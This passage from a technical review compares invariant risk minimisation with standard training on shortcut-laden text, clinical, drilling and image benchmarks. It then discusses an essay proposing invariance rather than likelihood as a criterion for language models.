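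Average test accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1, and IRMv1 did better on every pair of professions. The gain was larger for professions that DistilBERT represents similarly (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%). But for attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRMv1 reached only 47.1%, a little worse than guessing. At the other extreme, disc jockeys and paralegals, the gain was only 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 13.2. The association between gender and profession occurs naturally in the data, but the researchers used resampling to make it vary between environments.

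Actors' names are a harder case. In ActorCorr, a dataset of film reviews, Morgan Freeman's name goes with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. The names replace existing mentions of actors in only 5% of the reviews. The name matches the sentiment in all of these reviews in one training environment and in 85% of them in the other, so the two environments differ in less than 1% of all reviews.

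Grunenwald and colleagues test each review as written, with the fitting name and with the misleading one. The last two columns of the table give the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls when the misleading name goes in:

| Method | OOD accuracy (%) | Fall, negative reviews | Fall, positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRMv1, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
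| IRMv1, λ = 25 | 74.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| IRMv1, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRMv1, λ = 75 | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

ERM and IRMv1 have similar OOD accuracy because this measure pools all three versions of the reviews, so ERM's correct predictions on reviews with fitting names offset its errors on those with misleading names. On reviews with misleading names alone, ERM scores 57.4% and IRMv1 at λ = 100 scores 67.1%.

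The average of the two falls is smallest at λ = 100 only because they have opposite signs. At this strength, adding Adam Sandler to a positive review makes the classifier more likely to classify it as positive. Ignoring the signs, the average effect of the names is 6.3 points at λ = 75 and 10.0 at λ = 100, so the stronger penalty leaves the classifier more sensitive to names. Grunenwald and colleagues suspect that the two names have unequal associations from DistilBERT's pre-training. The penalty depends only on the overall scale of the outputs, so it can't correct this separately for each class.

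### Choosing λ without the test environment

All these gains depend on a suitable λ, and there is no reliable way to find one from the training environments alone. Accuracy on held-out training examples is a poor guide because the shortcut still works on them. Picking the λ with the highest held-out accuracy would have selected ERM over IRMv1 in all nine text settings, even for the Amazon reviews where ERM had a test accuracy of 11.7%.

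Holding out a whole training environment for validation helps only if the shortcut is weak enough in that environment. On Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so a network that follows colour scores better whichever one is held out. With only two training environments, holding one out also leaves only one to train on, and the penalty depends on comparing environments.

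One can also choose λ by accuracy in the test environment, but IRM is meant for cases where that environment is unknown. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ this way for their main experiments. They tried four values from 50 to 125 and settled on 100, which had the best or nearly the best OOD accuracy in 31 of 48 comparisons. The exact value usually mattered little, but on AG News with article length as the shortcut and 20% label noise, raising λ from 100 to 125 lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 61.2%. They used λ = 1,000 for the biographies, while 10 gave the best OOD accuracy with actors' names, so the useful value varied by a factor of 100 even with the same encoder and kind of classifier.

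Tan and colleagues found that they could predict worst-group accuracy after a shift from how far the relation between data source and label had moved in the test ($R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.97), but not from worst-group accuracy on the training distribution. They recommend resampling labelled data to vary this relation and measuring how quickly a model deteriorates. One could choose λ in the same way, without any deployment data. But this requires knowing which relation to vary, and anyone who knows that can also remove the relation from the training data directly.

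### Data sources as environments

When researchers merge data from several hospitals or websites, a model can use the source as a shortcut. Tan and colleagues use the term "provenance shift" for a change in the relation between source and label. In one of their tasks, a classifier must find mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two institutions. They sample the training data so that both labels and both institutions are equally frequent overall, but mentions are four times as common at one institution as at the other, with rates of about 80% and 20%. The OOD test swaps these rates between the institutions.

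They tuned every method with 16 random searches, chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data and ran each final setting five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the swap. The second task is to predict deaths in hospital, with the route of admission as the source, and the third is to detect hate speech in forum posts and synthetic text:

| Method | Drug abuse | Hospital deaths | Hate speech | Average |
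|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.51 ± 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.65 |

IRM's lead over ERM is within the error bars. Upsampling repeats examples and downsampling discards them until source and label are unrelated. Both methods clearly beat IRM on the last two tasks. Results were broadly similar when sex, race or text genre replaced the source.

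Here each source serves as one environment, which seems a poor fit for IRM. Suppose a phrase in the notes indicates the correct label 75% of the time at both institutions, whatever the label. When the phrase suggests drug abuse, the probability of drug abuse is 43% at the institution with the low rate and 92% at the other. A classifier that uses only the phrase is therefore not optimal at either institution and violates the original IRM constraint. A classifier that also recognises the institution can give the right probability at both, so it satisfies the constraint even though it relies on the feature that will fail.

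IRMv1 does no better in this example. Both classifiers have zero penalty, and the one that recognises the institution has the lower training loss, 0.42 against 0.56. That classifier is right 80% of the time in training and 20% after the swap. (These figures come from a worked example, not published results.) Downsampling makes drug abuse equally common at both institutions, so the institution is no longer useful for prediction.

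IRM requires that the label not depend on the source among examples with the same features, whereas Tan and colleagues derive, for this problem, that the prediction should not depend on the source among examples with the same label. Grunenwald and colleagues make a related point about tasks in which the label causes the features, such as predicting a film's genre from a plot summary, where the genre influences the wording. If class frequencies differ between environments, the best prediction from the same text also differs, and enforcing a common predictor does harm. Their good results do not extend to this case because they kept the classes balanced throughout.

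### Vibrations in oil wells

In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result with natural environments. A drill bit deep underground can stick and then spin free at several times its normal speed, which damages the equipment. The researchers predict the severity of this motion from 60 seconds of surface measurements. Each well is an environment, and the three test wells come from different fields than the six training wells.

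Compared with the baseline network, IRM lowered the error by 11.8%, 7.0% and 6.5% on the three wells, an average of 8.4%. Adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the well, lowered it by 10.9% on average. Yahia and colleagues also report that detection of severe events rose from 20% to 60%. The errors are averages over five runs, reported without a measure of spread.

The penalty may account for little of IRM's gain. The researchers tried five values of λ from 0.01 to 1,000 and chose 1. In the two-feature model with Colored MNIST rates, this strength moves the colour loading only from 0.598 to 0.591. Wells may differ more than those two environments do, but the IRM network also differed from the baseline in other ways. It had several extra layers between the recurrent part and the output, and its objective added up one loss per well. If the baseline averaged over all sequences,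 the largest training well, with 255,687 sequences, would have counted about 17 times as much as the smallest. A fair test would train the same network with the same weighting at λ = 0.

Retraining on labelled data from the test well helped at least as much as IRM. After brief retraining on the first 10% of each test well, the baseline had errors of 0.110, 0.060 and 0.100, compared with 0.120, 0.080 and 0.100 for IRM without retraining. Neither approach could correct certain errors, such as those that arose when friction along the drill pipe absorbed the vibrations before they reached the surface.

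### Backgrounds in photographs

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compare IRM and ERM on images, using a pre-trained ResNet-50 and 20 random hyperparameter searches. In Waterbirds, the background (land or water) is a shortcut for the type of bird. Spawrious consists of synthetic pictures of dogs, and the shortcut for the breed is again the background:

| Task | ERM, average (%) | IRM, average (%) | ERM, worst group (%) | IRM, worst group (%) |
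|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0 ± 2.9 | 65.1 ± 1.1 | 25.1 ± 2.5 | 64.6 ± 0.9 |
| Waterbirds | 62.9 ± 15.8 | 89.2 ± 2.4 | 23.7 ± 21.1 | 84.4 ± 3.0 |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0 ± 1.1 | 93.0 ± 1.3 | 84.1 ± 2.0 | 86.2 ± 3.1 |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 54.9 ± 2.5 | 35.2 ± 2.3 |

The ERM and IRM results are not quite directly comparable, because ERM sampled its training images at random and IRM drew equally from each environment. On Waterbirds, four other methods that used the same sampling as IRM each averaged between 89.6% and 90.8%. Their penalties have little in common, so the shared sampling may explain much of the gain over ERM.

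On the hard version of Spawrious, the problem is specific to IRM. Three of those methods scored between 76.6% and 76.8%, close to ERM, while IRM scored almost 13 points below ERM. In this version the backgrounds change in groups, for example from dirt and snow to beach and jungle. If "dirt or snow" went with the same breeds in every training environment, it would be a pseudo-invariant feature, which an invariance penalty cannot remove. This would explain why IRM fails to beat ERM, but not why it does so much worse. The size of the gap looks more like a failure of optimisation.

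### Where IRM helped

The next table sets the recent comparisons side by side, with differences in average accuracy unless it states otherwise:

| Study and task | Environments | Spurious relation in training, then in the test | IRM compared with ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunenwald and colleagues, label-generated words | Constructed | Right 70% and 90% of the time, then 0% | +38 to +58 points |
| Same study, gender and profession | Resampled | 99% and 80%, then 0% | +35 points |
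| Same study, actors' names | Constructed | 100% and 85%, in 5% of reviews, then mixed | +0.6 (λ = 10) or −3.5 (λ = 100) |
| Medina and colleagues, Waterbirds | Constructed | Varying mix of birds and backgrounds | +26 points, partly from sampling |
| Same study, hard Spawrious | From the benchmark | Groups of backgrounds, then different groups | −13 points |
| Tan and colleagues, merged sources | Data sources | Label rates of 20% and 80%, then swapped | +2 points in the worst group |
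| Yahia and colleagues, drilling | Wells | Not measured | 8% lower error |

The large gains all come from tasks where the experimenters knew the shortcut and made its reliability differ between environments. In the text experiments, its reliability differed by about 20 points and the test reversed the shortcut completely, which favours IRM most. When the cue was actors' names, its reliability differed by 15 points, but the names were so rare that the environments were almost identical overall.

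A large difference between environments does not always expose a shortcut. The label is 60 points more common in one of the merged sources than in the other, but each environment contains only one source, so comparing environments does not reveal the source as a shortcut. An alternative would be to create two training sets that both contain notes from both institutions but differ in how strongly institution and label are associated. This would match the design that worked for gender and profession, but it would require about as much knowledge as balancing the data, and no study here compares the two approaches.

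### Invariance instead of likelihood

Language models learn by maximising likelihood, which means making the text in their training data as probable as possible. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz argues that likelihood is the wrong test of truth. A true statement can be unlikely, since improbable things happen every day, and a false one becomes likely if the training data repeat it often enough. If the largest source in the training data said that the capital of France is Berlin and all the others disagreed, a sensible reader would dismiss that source, but a model trained to maximise likelihood would give the claim a probability in proportion to how often it appeared.

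Lopez-Paz proposes invariance as a better criterion. He takes the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a fact is objective if it stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer or measuring method. On this view, IRM is a special case in which the training environments are the transformations and the shared classifier stays the same. He thinks IRM struggled in practice partly because its optimisation problem is hard, and partly because a label gives only a few bits of information about how a classifier reached it. A language model can write out its reasoning, which might show that it identified a waterbird from the water in the background.

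His proposal is mainly a way of questioning a trained model, with no new training objective. The model first lists perspectives that could affect the answer to a question, such as those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist for a set of symptoms. It answers from each perspective, then responds to a final prompt by identifying what all the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. One can also fine-tune the model on the result. Unlike self-consistency, an existing technique that takes the majority answer to a repeated question, this procedure changes the context each time.

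The essay contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the procedure makes answers more accurate. It cites two results, neither of which tests the proposal. Theoretical work by Ahuja and Mansouri finds that written reasoning steps help a model generalise under suitable conditions, and Veličković and colleagues show that selecting models by likelihood can favour the less accurate model outside the training distribution. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, an earlier attempt to train language models for invariance, by Peyrard and colleagues in 2022, had clearer benefits in controlled experiments on removing bias than on broad, mixed collections of text.

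IRM also compares predictions with correct labels in each environment, whereas the prompting procedure compares a model's answers only with one another. A model that learned the same error from all its sources would repeat it from every perspective. Lopez-Paz acknowledges this and suggests using different models, retrieved documents or experiments as environments. He also recognises that requiring agreement across too many perspectives may leave only an empty answer, and that no general rule determines which perspectives to include.
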